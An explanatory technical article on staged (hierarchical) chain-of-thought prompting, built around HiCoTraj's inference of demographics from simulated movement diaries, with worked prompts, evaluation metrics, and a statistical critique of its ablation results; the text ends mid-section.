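# Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought Prompting: Staged Extraction, Analysis and Inference over Data

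## What is hierarchical chain-of-thought prompting?

Hierarchical chain-of-thought prompting is a way of instructing a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) to work through data in stages, from concrete facts to an abstract conclusion. Usually the model first lists what is in the data, then describes the patterns in that list, and only then gives an answer, often in a fixed format that another program can read. The method is meant for questions whose answers have to be inferred because they don't appear in the data, such as estimating a person's income from a record of where they went or predicting the likely course of a fire from a set of observations. Such instructions are called staged prompts for short.

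### One task, three prompts

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. A user can ask the same question in several ways. As an example, below are four lines from a fictional person's diary, in the format that *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used to have language models infer age, income and education from movement records.

> Monday, 06:05–14:20 (495 mins): Northside Freight Depot – Work
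> Monday, 14:45–15:10 (25 mins): Dollar Corner – Shopping
> Tuesday, 06:02–14:25 (503 mins): Northside Freight Depot – Work
> Saturday, 10:30–12:15 (105 mins): Riverside Park – Leisure

The user wants to know whether this person's income is low, middle or high. The simplest option is to give the model the diary and ask only for the label. The model answers "low" with no explanation. Researchers call a model's score with this method the direct-answer baseline.

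Alternatively, the user adds the words "think step by step". The model might then write that the person works early shifts at a freight depot, that such jobs tend to pay modestly, that using a discount shop is consistent with this, and that the answer is therefore "low". Asking for intermediate reasoning before the answer is called chain-of-thought prompting. The reasoning mixes observations and guesses in no set order.

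A staged prompt separates them:

> Stage 1: List the places, times and durations in the diary. Do not interpret them.
> Stage 2: From that list, describe the person's routine, spending and leisure.
> Stage 3: From that description, choose low, middle or high. Give the label, your confidence from 1 to 5, and the evidence.

In the extraction stage, the model lists two work visits of more than eight hours, one short shopping trip and one visit to a park. In the analysis stage, it describes a regular early shift, cheap shopping and free leisure. In the inference stage, it gives the label "low", perhaps with a confidence of 3. This last output is structured, meaning that the answer is in named fields that software can read directly.

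All three prompts produce the same label here, and it may well be wrong. The diary doesn't record what this person does at the depot, and a shift manager's diary would have the same entries as a loader's. The stages change how much of the reasoning behind the label the model writes out, and whether it separates the facts from its interpretation.

All of these prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain instructions but no solved examples. If the user added two other people's diaries along with their true incomes, the prompt would become few-shot, specifically two-shot. Zero-shot prompts matter for this kind of work because labelled data are scarce, since few people share both a month of their movements and their income.

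### Where the idea came from

Staged prompts grew out of five papers from 2022 and 2023. All five tested models of the GPT-3 generation, which are far weaker than current ones, so the reported scores are weak evidence of how much a staged prompt would help today.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added written steps to the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples without steps, but when the examples included steps, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

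Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This phrase raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. They used a second prompt to extract the final answer in the right format, an early example of separating reasoning from reporting.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model split a problem into easier subproblems and solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. This method was 74.0% accurate at joining the last letters of twelve words, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting.

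*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each kind of subtask its own handler. An engineer could then test a weak handler alone, rewrite its prompt, or replace it with a trained model or ordinary code.

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought decomposition to zero-shot prompts by asking the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. A fuller version, which also told the model to extract the relevant variables and their values, averaged 76.7% accuracy on six arithmetic datasets, compared with 70.4% for "think step by step".

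The instruction to list a problem's variables is a forerunner of the extraction stage, but it has worked poorly on its own. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for the variables but not a plan, and it did worse than "think step by step" alone on the two sets of maths problems where they compared them. They attributed this to the missing plan.

A staged prompt also differs from the five methods in that its stages are the same for every input. The prompt's writer decides in advance that extraction comes first, then analysis, then inference, whether the input is the freight worker's diary or someone else's. In least-to-most prompting, by contrast, the subproblems depend on the problem, so a question about apples breaks up differently from one about train journeys.

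Enthusiasm for written steps has since cooled. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey the research and conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, with small or even negative effects in other areas. Many current models are also reasoning models, trained to write out reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user requests it. Guessing an income from a diary is not a mathematical problem, so this evidence suggests that plain step-by-step prompting would probably help little. Xie and colleagues cite the same finding about symbolic tasks as their reason for designing stages specifically for movement data. They hypothesize that the right structure can succeed where generic step-by-step prompting does not.

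### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

The literature uses "hierarchical" in two different senses, and HiCoTraj and Hi-CoT, despite their similar names, are hierarchical in different senses.

In HiCoTraj, each level of the hierarchy is more abstract than the last. The prompt's author sets the levels, and the model works from timestamps and venue names, through habits, to a demographic label. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about how fires behave, has a similar hierarchy of four steps, in which the model identifies the relevant observations, infers the hidden physical state, connects that state to a mechanism and derives the consequence. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) similarly describes legal analysis as moving from specific facts to intermediate concepts and then to high-level issues.

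In Hi-CoT, the two levels of the hierarchy are planning and execution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought*, prompt the model to alternate between an instruction, which states what to do next, and an execution, which does it. In their sample problem, Alice buys 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5. The model plans to work out the cost of the apples and gets $12, plans to work out the cost of the oranges and gets $10, then plans to add them and gets $22. The number of steps is not fixed beforehand, and each new plan depends on the previous result. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses "hierarchical" in the same sense, but trains a single model to separate planning from tool use instead of relying on a prompt.

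With the diary, the alternating method might have the model look at weekday mornings, find the depot, and then decide from that finding to look for signs of seniority there. Hierarchical prompting doesn't let the model change its next step in this way, so if the extraction stage leaves out a detail that turns out to matter, the later stages may never pick it up. But it produces the same kinds of output for every diary, which a researcher with six thousand diaries needs.

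*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* argues that hierarchies imposed from outside, including planning by prompt, may break the continuity of the model's reasoning. The objection concerns planning prompts, but it applies at least as strongly to a ladder that a prompt author built before seeing the data.

*Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) represents prompting methods as graphs, with each step in solving the task as a node. A direct answer has no nodes between question and reply, chain-of-thought prompting forms a single path, and tree methods fork so that the model can try alternatives and drop the bad ones. Both kinds of hierarchical prompt also follow a single path, but their steps have different jobs, unlike those in an ordinary chain.

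Inference over data mostly calls for the ladder, which is what "staged prompt" refers to. Results for the alternating method are still useful as indirect evidence, but they come from mathematics, where written steps were already known to help.

### The claim about accuracy

Supporters of staged prompts claim that the stages make answers more accurate. Huang and colleagues explicitly claim this for Hi-CoT. Xie and colleagues are more careful. They call HiCoTraj's performance "competitive" and report that the full set of stages scored slightly better than versions with one stage missing. Readers need a few standard measures to judge such claims.

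Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose six out of ten people have middle incomes, two have low incomes and two have high incomes. A model that labels all ten "middle" without using the data would still have an accuracy of 0.6.

Precision and recall expose the trick because they are calculated for one class at a time. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. The model used the label "middle" ten times and was right six times, so its precision for that class is 0.6. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly. It correctly labeled all six middle earners, for a recall of 1.0. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.75 for the middle class. The model correctly labeled no one in the low and high classes, so both of their F1 scores are 0.

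Macro F1 is the average of the class scores, (0.75 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.25. Rare classes count as much as common ones, so a large gap between accuracy and macro F1 usually means that a model is favoring the common labels. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a baseline for comparison. On a large dataset, random guessing cannot raise macro F1 above one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.25 for four age groups and about 0.17 for six income brackets.

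Two different formulas are called macro F1, as Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall first and compute a single F1 from those averages. Suppose a model classifies nine workers and one retiree, labeling one worker correctly and everybody else as retired. Averaging the F1 scores gives 0.20, while taking the F1 of the averages gives 0.56. Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can reach 0.5 and that the choice of formula can change which of two models scores higher, so macro F1 scores from different papers are only comparable if the formula is the same.

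Even a clean gain in accuracy does not show that the stages caused it. To test that, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove one part of a method and measure again. If a full staged prompt gets 60 answers in 100 right and the same prompt without its extraction stage gets 58, the extraction stage adds about two points on that test, provided the difference is not noise. Wei and colleagues ran ablations on their own method. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and in another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both versions did about as well as direct answering, which counts against the idea that written steps help merely by giving the model more room to compute or by calling up relevant knowledge.

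*FireWorldBench* gives the model identical observations with and without its four-stage instruction and scores only the final answer. This is a fair test of the instruction as a whole, but a gain could come from writing anything at all before answering. To show that the stages themselves help, the staged prompt must also outperform a plain "think step by step" prompt.

### The claim about transparency

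The other claim is that stages make the reasoning visible. Xie and colleagues promise "transparent reasoning chains", and Huang and colleagues call their traces interpretable and auditable. The idea goes back to Wei and colleagues, who called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that how to fully describe the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

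The doubt is about faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026) notes that written steps may contain invented or after-the-fact justifications, but are still easier to check than a bare answer. In the diary example, anyone can check the extraction stage against the source, which either lists a 495-minute visit to the depot on Monday or doesn't. The inference stage is harder to check. The model may cite the discount shop as its evidence for a low income when the word "Freight" alone would have produced the same label, and a reader couldn't tell this from the written stages.

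## How does a three-stage prompt turn raw data into an inference?

HiCoTraj rewrites a person's movement records as text, then applies a staged prompt to that text. Xie and colleagues ran it on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small models that anyone can download, with data on 6,000 people. They explain the stages using income, as does the example below, which follows one invented person's week through every stage.

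### From movement records to text

HiCoTraj uses the dataset published in *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024). Each row of the dataset's main table records a stay point, a period that one person spent in one place, with a person number, a place number, a start time and an end time. A second table gives each place's name, coordinates and possible activities. A language model can do little with the information that person 1 was at place 89362 from 09:01 to 17:05, so HiCoTraj joins the two tables and writes out the result in words.

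The text combines an activity chronicle, with one line for each visit in a week, and summary statistics, such as how often the person visited each kind of place and how weekdays compared with weekends. Xie and colleagues want the chronicle to preserve small choices, such as which shop someone uses, and the statistics to capture larger habits, such as the balance of work and leisure.

Here is such a text for the invented person. It omits stays at home to save space and adds line numbers for later stages to cite.

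> 1. Monday, February 5 (Weekday) - 07:38-15:32 (474 mins): Alder Street Elementary - Work, School, DropOff
> 2. Monday, February 5 (Weekday) - 15:51-16:24 (33 mins): Save-Rite Market - Work, BuyGoods, DropOff
> 3. Tuesday, February 6 (Weekday) - 07:41-15:29 (468 mins): Alder Street Elementary - Work, School, DropOff
> 4. Wednesday, February 7 (Weekday) - 07:36-17:05 (569 mins): Alder Street Elementary - Work, School, DropOff
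> 5. Thursday, February 8 (Weekday) - 07:40-15:35 (475 mins): Alder Street Elementary - Work, School, DropOff
> 6. Thursday, February 8 (Weekday) - 16:02-16:55 (53 mins): Eastside Family Clinic - Work, HealthCare, DropOff
> 7. Friday, February 9 (Weekday) - 07:39-15:30 (471 mins): Alder Street Elementary - Work, School, DropOff
> 8. Friday, February 9 (Weekday) - 18:10-19:22 (72 mins): Lupita's Kitchen - Work, EatOut, DropOff
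> 9. Saturday, February 10 (Weekend) - 09:30-10:41 (71 mins): Mill Creek Park - Recreation, Exercise, DropOff
> 10. Saturday, February 10 (Weekend) - 11:05-11:52 (47 mins): Save-Rite Market - Work, BuyGoods, DropOff
> 11. Sunday, February 11 (Weekend) - 10:02-11:31 (89 mins): St. Brendan's Church - Work, Religious, DropOff
>
> Average visits on weekdays: 1.6, weekends: 1.5. Most visited: Alder Street Elementary (5 visits, 41 hours), Save-Rite Market (2 visits, 80 minutes).

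The labels at the end of each line are easy to misread as a record of what the visitor did. The freight worker's diary had one activity per visit, but Stanford and colleagues attached activity types to places, so a school is labelled Work, School and DropOff no matter who goes there or why. Xie and colleagues' sample line has a 63-minute stop at a business called Bear Wire, labelled "Work, Services, DropOff", so the visitor could be an employee, a customer or somebody giving a friend a lift. DropOff is the least informative label because it is valid at about 2.8 million places in the dataset, more than any other type.

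### The extraction stage

The model first receives the chronicle and the statistics, with an instruction to describe them and not interpret them. Xie and colleagues ask for four kinds of feature: the places visited and their types, the timing of visits, their geographic spread, and the sequences in which they occur. For the invented person, a good output would be:

> - Places: Alder Street Elementary (lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 7), Save-Rite Market (2, 10), Eastside Family Clinic (6), Lupita's Kitchen (8), Mill Creek Park (9), St. Brendan's Church (11).
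> - Times: five weekday stays at the school, all starting between 07:36 and 07:41. Four last between 468 and 475 minutes, and Wednesday's lasts 569.
> - Geographic spread: no distances or districts recorded.
> - Sequences: school then supermarket on Monday, school then clinic on Thursday, park then supermarket on Saturday.

The word "teacher" is correctly absent. A stay of nearly eight hours makes a school run very unlikely, but drawing that conclusion is already interpretation. The third item has little detail because the chronicle, as Xie and colleagues describe it, has place names but no coordinates. Many place names in NUMOSIM belong to real places in Los Angeles, so a model might supply a location from its training data, at a stage meant to exclude outside knowledge.

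The boundary between extraction and analysis is also less sharp than it sounds. Xie and colleagues list the consistency of a person's routine both as a timing feature to extract and as a pattern to analyse in the next stage. Start times between 07:36 and 07:41 are facts, but calling them "a consistent routine" is a mild judgement.

The researchers separate extraction from interpretation because they think language models extract well. The model only has to pick out what is in the text, much as it would when summarising, and they consider hallucination (invented content) minimal in such tasks. They also expect the ban on interpretation to tie the output to observable evidence. Both claims are plausible, but they report no test of either. They scored the final labels and did not count how many extracted facts matched the chronicle.

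Results from medicine are a reason to count. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* tested how well models pull tumour markers out of pathology reports, and it describes hallucination as a common complication. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o mini's precision for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, was between 56% and 60%, so about four in ten of its positive findings were wrong. The study did not measure hallucination directly, and some wrong values may come from misreading the report. Pathology reports are also much messier than a chronicle with one visit per line, and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model. A current model would probably copy the example week almost perfectly, but this is less certain for the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that Xie and colleagues used.

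Some intermediate steps can be checked automatically. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*, had a strong model reason about time series (measurements in time order) in six steps: understand the task, identify key attributes, isolate the critical segments, draft an answer, reflect on it and summarise. They then trained smaller models using rewards based on automatic checks of every step except the choice of segments and the reflection, which they left unchecked so that the models could explore. Checking would be simpler in the movement case, because ordinary code can compare every extracted time and place with the table.

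### The analysis stage

Next, the model turns the list into a description of how the person lives, under five headings: temporal, economic, social, spatial and stability patterns. For the invented person it might write:

> - Temporal: The weekday schedule is full-time with early starts, probably for a job at the school. Weekends are free.
> - Economic: The person buys groceries at one ordinary supermarket, eats at a restaurant once, and otherwise spends no money on leisure.
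> - Social: The person goes to church on Sunday and out one evening.
> - Spatial: Gaps of 19 to 27 minutes between back-to-back stops suggest that the person's life stays within one part of the city.
> - Stability: The week is very regular, and arrivals at the school are within five minutes of each other.

Xie and colleagues add this layer between the list of visits and the demographic label so that the model can combine weak signals, such as budget shops, regular hours and a small radius, before it commits to a label. They also want to keep lifestyle interpretation separate from demographic prediction, so the model should not mention income at this stage.

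The economic heading makes that separation hard to maintain. The data contain no prices, so the model has to judge spending from names, and "Save-Rite" suggests low prices whether or not the store has them. Once the model has written that this person shops cheaply, it has made most of the income inference, and the next stage will score shopping again using the same description. Xie and colleagues did not check these descriptions, and NUMOSIM has no spending records to check them against.

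A model can also describe patterns that it expected before it saw the data. Cho, Ka and colleagues (2024), in *DSAI*, asked GPT-4o to list what good advertising slogans have in common, based on a set of highly rated examples. When they presented badly rated slogans as the good ones, 89.5% of the items on the new list matched items on the original. With no slogans, GPT-4o produced 88.9% of the criteria that experts use, compared with 66.7% when it saw the highly rated examples. These results are relevant mainly to the analysis stage and are weak evidence about copying times and places, because describing a collection of slogans is more abstract than listing one person's visits. Beliefs about how rich and poor people spend their weekends are also at least as familiar to a language model as advice on slogans.

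### The inference stage

In the last stage, the model receives its full responses from the first two. For income, it scores five indicators from 1 to 10: how expensive the places are, what the neighbourhoods are like, what the leisure costs, which kind of shops the person uses, and how they commute. It then chooses one of six brackets (under $15,000, $15,000 to $35,000, $35,000 to $75,000, $75,000 to $125,000, $125,000 to $200,000, and above that) and adds a confidence score from 1 to 5, its evidence, and a ranked list of alternatives. The invented person's result might be:

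> - Scores: places 4, neighbourhood 5, leisure 3, shopping 4, commuting 5.
> - Income: middle ($35,000 to $75,000). Confidence: 3.
> - Evidence: regular full-time hours at a school, an ordinary supermarket, mostly free leisure activities.
> - Alternatives: low ($15,000 to $35,000) if the person is an aide or a cleaner, or upper-middle ($75,000 to $125,000) if they are a senior teacher or the head teacher.

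Xie and colleagues use a fixed format so that researchers can score predictions automatically and see in the evidence field how the label relates to the visits. They still needed a separate parser for each model to make the categories and formats consistent.

Two of the scores in the example are guesses, because nothing in the chronicle identifies a neighbourhood or a means of transport. A model that has to give a number will probably choose one near the middle, which is indistinguishable from a real finding of "average". Xie and colleagues don't define the ends of the scale, explain how the five scores should combine or mention an option for missing evidence. The model can therefore weigh the scores in any way, and its inference could even contradict them.

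The dataset weakens some of these indicators further. Xie and colleagues' abstract refers to real-world trajectories, but NUMOSIM is a simulation of 200,000 people in Los Angeles over eight weeks. Stanford and colleagues trained a model on a national travel survey and used it to generate each person's activity schedule from their demographic details, so income may well affect when a simulated person works or shops. A separate procedure then chose the places, using statistics such as average commute times, daily distance and the number of locations people visit. Stanford and colleagues mention no role for income in that choice. They also timed all trips by road speed limits, so a bus passenger's arrival times would look the same as a driver's.

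If that description is complete, a simulated high earner is about as likely to shop at Save-Rite as anyone else who lives nearby. A model could then reason sensibly from shop to income and still get the income wrong. HiCoTraj's modest income scores may therefore understate what the prompt could do with real people's movements, where shops and incomes are related. The scores also can't show that the method interprets those relations correctly.

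### What the description leaves open

Xie and colleagues state that the inference stage uses the full responses from the earlier stages. They don't state whether each stage is a separate call to the model, or whether the later stages see the chronicle again. The possibilities are easier to compare in symbols. Let *x* be the chronicle and statistics, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the instructions for the stages, and *M* the model. If each call receives only what earlier calls produced, then:

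> facts = *M*(*p*₁, *x*)
>
> patterns = *M*(*p*₂, facts)
>
> answer = *M*(*p*₃, facts, patterns)

In this version, later stages cannot recover a detail that the extraction stage omits, such as Wednesday's longer day. Re-grounding changes the last line to *M*(*p*₃, *x*, facts, patterns), which lets the model consult the source again. If the stages are successive messages in one conversation, the chronicle normally stays in the model's context and the effect is similar.

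In a single call, the model gets *x* and all three instructions at once and writes the facts, patterns and answer in one response. Because the prompt already includes the question about income, the model may select facts that suit a guess it has already made. But a model that isn't given the question may write vague, generic descriptions, as GPT-4o did when Cho and colleagues gave it unlabelled groups of texts without the purpose of the task. Their remedy was to specify what to look at without revealing the goal. HiCoTraj's four kinds of feature could serve the same purpose if the first call contained nothing else.

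Xie and colleagues also don't state how many weeks of a person's data go into one prompt. The chronicles are weekly and the dataset covers eight weeks. The number included matters because a clinic visit every Thursday means something different from a single visit.

### A reusable skeleton

The prompt below follows HiCoTraj's stages, but its wording is new. The parts in braces change with the task.

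```
DATA
{one numbered line per record}
{summary statistics, calculated by code}

STAGE 1: FACTS
From the data above, list:
- {places or entities, with counts}
- {times and durations}
- {location or spread}
- {sequences that repeat}
Give the line numbers for every fact.
Write "not recorded" for anything missing from the data.
If two records conflict, list both.
Do not explain the facts or describe the person.

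STAGE 2: PATTERNS
From the Stage 1 list, write one or two
sentences on each of: {dimensions}.
Name the facts behind each sentence.
If the facts allow a second reading, give it.
Do not mention {the target attribute}.

STAGE 3: ANSWER
From Stages 1 and 2, score each indicator from
1 ({meaning}) to 10 ({meaning}), or write
"no evidence": {indicators}.
Then return these fields in this order:
  evidence:     facts for and against
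  alternatives: other possible labels, ranked
  missing:      information that would settle it
  label:        one of {allowed labels}
  confidence:   1 ({meaning}) to 5 ({meaning})
```

The three stages, the ban on early interpretation, the indicator scores and most of the final fields come from HiCoTraj. Several additions come from clinical prompts, whose writers have to worry more about invented facts. "Not recorded" is modelled on a prompt for hospital discharge summaries in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026). That prompt tells the model to prefer "not_documented" to a guess, but it also lets the model extract what a note "strongly implies", which is a looser rule than HiCoTraj's.

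The instruction about conflicts follows *EviDx* (2026), which describes a medical diagnosis system. Its extraction prompt tells the model to record both the patient's account and the examination findings without resolving conflicts between them, and to note absences such as "no fever". A second prompt has the model audit the draft against the raw text. In the movement example, a recorded absence could be that the person never visited a workplace at the weekend.

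The "missing" field has a counterpart in *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), where the last of three stages produces a confidence level, lists of uncertainties and missing information, and the final diagnosis. The model ranks candidate diagnoses in the first stage and argues for the top one in the second. If the final diagnosis differs from the first guess, the model has to justify the change with evidence. HiCoTraj delays the guess, which should make the model less likely to interpret the facts to fit it, though Xie and colleagues did not compare the two orders.

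The skeleton deliberately asks for evidence and alternatives before the label, whereas Xie and colleagues list the bracket first, followed by the confidence score, the evidence and the alternatives. Language models write in sequence, so if the output follows Xie and colleagues' order, the model chooses the bracket before it writes any alternatives, and they can't change its choice. Wei and colleagues' ablation with the reasoning placed after the answer is consistent with this.

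### The same pattern with other data

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning for Time Series Classification by Tailored Thinking* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three rounds of prompting to sort time series into classes. In the first round, the model compares two labelled examples from each class on six characteristics, such as trend, repeating cycles and outliers. The prompt tells it to state when it finds no difference. In the second round, the model studies three cases, each with a trained classifier's prediction and the correct answer. The model receives the series it has to classify only in the third round, together with the classifier's prediction. It then describes the pattern, makes a preliminary choice, reviews the alternatives and decides.

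This method isn't zero-shot, and its early rounds teach the model about the classes instead of extracting facts from the case at hand. Each round's reasoning depends on the previous round's reasoning and on fresh data, whereas HiCoTraj leaves open what each stage's reasoning depends on. As in the skeleton, the model reviews alternatives before making the final decision.

The system most similar to HiCoTraj is *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which infers changes in depression and anxiety from phone and wearable data. It gives a model two 14-day windows of daily readings, at least 50 days apart, and the person's questionnaire score from the earlier date. Four separate calls each produce a short narrative of what changed in one kind of behaviour (sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use), ending with a cautious verdict of improvement, stability or worsening.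 A fifth call combines the four narratives. A sixth estimates how the person would now answer the questionnaire's two items on depression or anxiety, and the change in the total gives the label.

Only the first four calls receive the sensor readings, so the later ones depend entirely on the narratives. Ji and colleagues did not test whether those narratives describe the readings accurately. The model interprets the readings from the start, using research findings supplied in the prompt, so there is no facts-only stage. The wording of these prompts may matter as much as their order. For depression, the sleep, activity and phone prompts instruct the model to treat a partial recovery as a meaningful improvement, and the prompt on movement between places instructs it to treat reduced confinement as improvement. None of the four has a matching instruction for a partial decline.

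## Do the stages themselves improve accuracy?

HiCoTraj's published results don't show that its stages improve accuracy. Removing a stage lowered the score by less than half a percentage point, and Xie and colleagues did not test the same models without any stages. Hi-CoT has produced larger gains, but on mathematics problems, and probably partly because of a limit on answer length. The best evidence from data tasks is a small study of emergency department notes.

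### How accurate is HiCoTraj?

Xie and colleagues randomly selected 6,000 of NUMOSIM's simulated people and had Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B infer each person's age group, income bracket and education level.

The table below gives the resulting scores. Xie and colleagues label most of their F1 scores "F1", but their ablation reports the same income score for Mistral-7B as macro F1, so the others are presumably macro F1 too. The last two columns, calculated here for comparison, give the macro F1 scores that someone could get by guessing, without reading any diaries.

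| Attribute (classes) | Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Same label for everyone, at that accuracy | Random labels in the right proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4) | Mistral-7B | 0.442 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| Age (4) | Qwen3-8B | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.134 | 0.250 |
| Income (6) | Mistral-7B | 0.293 | 0.133 | 0.076 | 0.167 |
| Income (6) | Qwen3-8B | 0.285 | 0.143 | 0.074 | 0.167 |
| Education (5) | Mistral-7B | 0.254 | 0.123 | 0.081 | 0.200 |
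| Education (5) | Qwen3-8B | 0.238 | 0.189 | 0.077 | 0.200 |

For the first kind of guessing, suppose that 29.3% of people are in one income bracket and a model gives everyone that label. Its accuracy is 0.293, the same as Mistral's. Its precision for that bracket is 0.293 and its recall is 1, so the F1 score is 2 × 0.293 ÷ 1.293 = 0.453. The other five brackets score 0, so the macro F1 is 0.453 ÷ 6, or about 0.076. Mistral's macro F1 of 0.133 is higher, so Mistral did more than repeat one label.

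Suppose someone assigns income brackets at random, in proportion to each bracket's share of the population. If 20% of people have middle incomes, a random 20% of the sample gets that label. One in five of those labels will be right, and one in five middle earners will receive one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.2. Each bracket's F1 score equals its share of the population, and the shares add up to 1, so the average over six brackets is always 1/6, or about 0.167. This is the ceiling for random guessing that Opitz described. Someone who knew only the distribution of incomes would therefore beat both models on macro F1 for income, and the same is true for education. Only the age scores are clearly better than this kind of guessing.

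The comparison is a little unfair to HiCoTraj, because its prompt doesn't include the population's income distribution. Random guessing would also probably be less accurate. But a real city's income distribution is easy to look up, so a user would have little reason not to use it.

Accuracy needs a different baseline, the share of people in the largest class, which Xie and colleagues don't report. All six accuracies are above uniform random guessing (0.25 for age, 0.167 for income and 0.2 for education). But if more than 29.3% of the sample are in one income bracket, always guessing that bracket is more accurate than HiCoTraj. Stanford and colleagues released every simulated person's demographic details along with the movement data, so checking this would take a few lines of code.

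Xie and colleagues note that the models were more accurate on income than on education, even though income has more categories. They conclude that mobility patterns related to income are more distinct, since income affects people's choice of venues, transport and neighbourhood. This doesn't follow, because accuracy also depends on how unevenly people are spread across the classes, and Qwen3-8B had a higher macro F1 on education. The explanation also fits the dataset poorly, as Stanford and colleagues don't mention income in their account of how the simulation chose venues.

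### The comparison with a trained model

Xie and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models, on labelled data from NUMOSIM. For each visit, the model received the duration, start time, day of the week and the place's activity types, but not its name. They trained it on different amounts of data and plotted the results for all three attributes.

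In Xie and colleagues' plot, the trained model's accuracy ranges from about 0.41 to 0.68 and its F1 score from about 0.38 to 0.65. Even its lowest accuracy is well above HiCoTraj's best for income (0.293) and education (0.254), and its lowest F1 score is above HiCoTraj's best for any attribute (0.330). Xie and colleagues write that the trained model "performs poorly on income" while HiCoTraj remains competitive, but that is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The trained model does get worse with less data, as they say, but it stayed above HiCoTraj on income and education at every amount they tried.

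Unlike the trained model, HiCoTraj needs no labels, so a researcher who has none can still use it. The trained model also learns from its labels how common each class is.

The dataset probably favoured the trained baseline as well. The simulation generated each person's activities and their times from demographic details. The baseline received nearly the same activity data, so it could learn to infer those details from the activities. HiCoTraj's extra information was the names of the places, which may be unrelated to income in this dataset.

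### What the ablation can show

To find out what each stage contributed, Xie and colleagues removed the extraction or analysis stage and again measured how well Mistral-7B predicted income.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 0.293 | 0.133 |
| Without the analysis stage | 0.290 | 0.131 |
| Without the extraction stage | 0.289 | 0.130 |

They conclude that the two stages provide complementary information and that the full version performs best. The larger difference in accuracy is 0.004, or 24 people out of 6,000, though because of rounding the true number could be from 18 to 30.

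Whether 24 people could be a matter of chance depends on how many answers changed. Both versions of the prompt were applied to the same people, so the right test is McNemar's, which ignores everyone whom both versions got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of people whom only the full version got right, and *c* the number whom only the shorter version got right. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

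> (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) > 3.84

Here *b* − *c* is 24, and 24² is 576, so *b* + *c* has to be below 150. The gain is therefore significant only if removing the extraction stage changed whether the prediction was right for fewer than about 150 of the 6,000 people. For the analysis stage, where the gap is 18 people, the limit is about 84. Xie and colleagues don't report these counts.

The real counts were probably higher. Suppose that removing a stage changed the label of one person in ten, and that those labels were right as often as the rest. Of the 600 people affected, about 175 would lose a right answer and about 175 would gain one. With a total of about 350, a gap of 24 would be well within the range of chance. For the total to fall below 150, the shorter prompt would have to leave about 96% of labels unchanged, which seems unlikely after the loss of a whole stage of writing.

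Both shorter versions scored lower than the full version on accuracy and F1. This consistency adds little evidence that the stages help, because accuracy and F1 are computed from the same answers and both versions are compared with the same full run. If that run scored slightly high by chance, all four differences would favor it.

In the ablation, the extraction stage added at most a point or two of accuracy to what the remaining stages could do, on this dataset and with this model. With 350 changed answers, the 95% confidence interval for its contribution runs from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 1. If the two versions' right answers were completely unrelated, nearly 2,500 answers would change, but the top of the interval would still be only about 2 points.

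Removing one stage at a time is weak evidence about whether the stages matter, because the remaining stage may make up for the missing one. For example, a model that has to describe someone's spending and routine can pick out the relevant visits as it writes, without listing them first. If the stages can replace each other like this, removing either one will have only a small effect, even if having at least one of them matters a lot. Testing this would require removing both stages and asking for the label directly, and Xie and colleagues report no such test.

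A better experiment could use the same 6,000 people to compare a label-only prompt, one that adds "think step by step", and the staged prompt. It would also run the staged prompt twice to measure how many labels change when the prompt stays the same. With *b* and *c* for each pair, a sample this large could reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

### What Hi-CoT does differently

The larger gains come from Hi-CoT's alternating instructions and executions, which Huang and colleagues tested on mathematics. Their prompt requires the model to start each instruction or execution with a marker and a step number, and to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find it.

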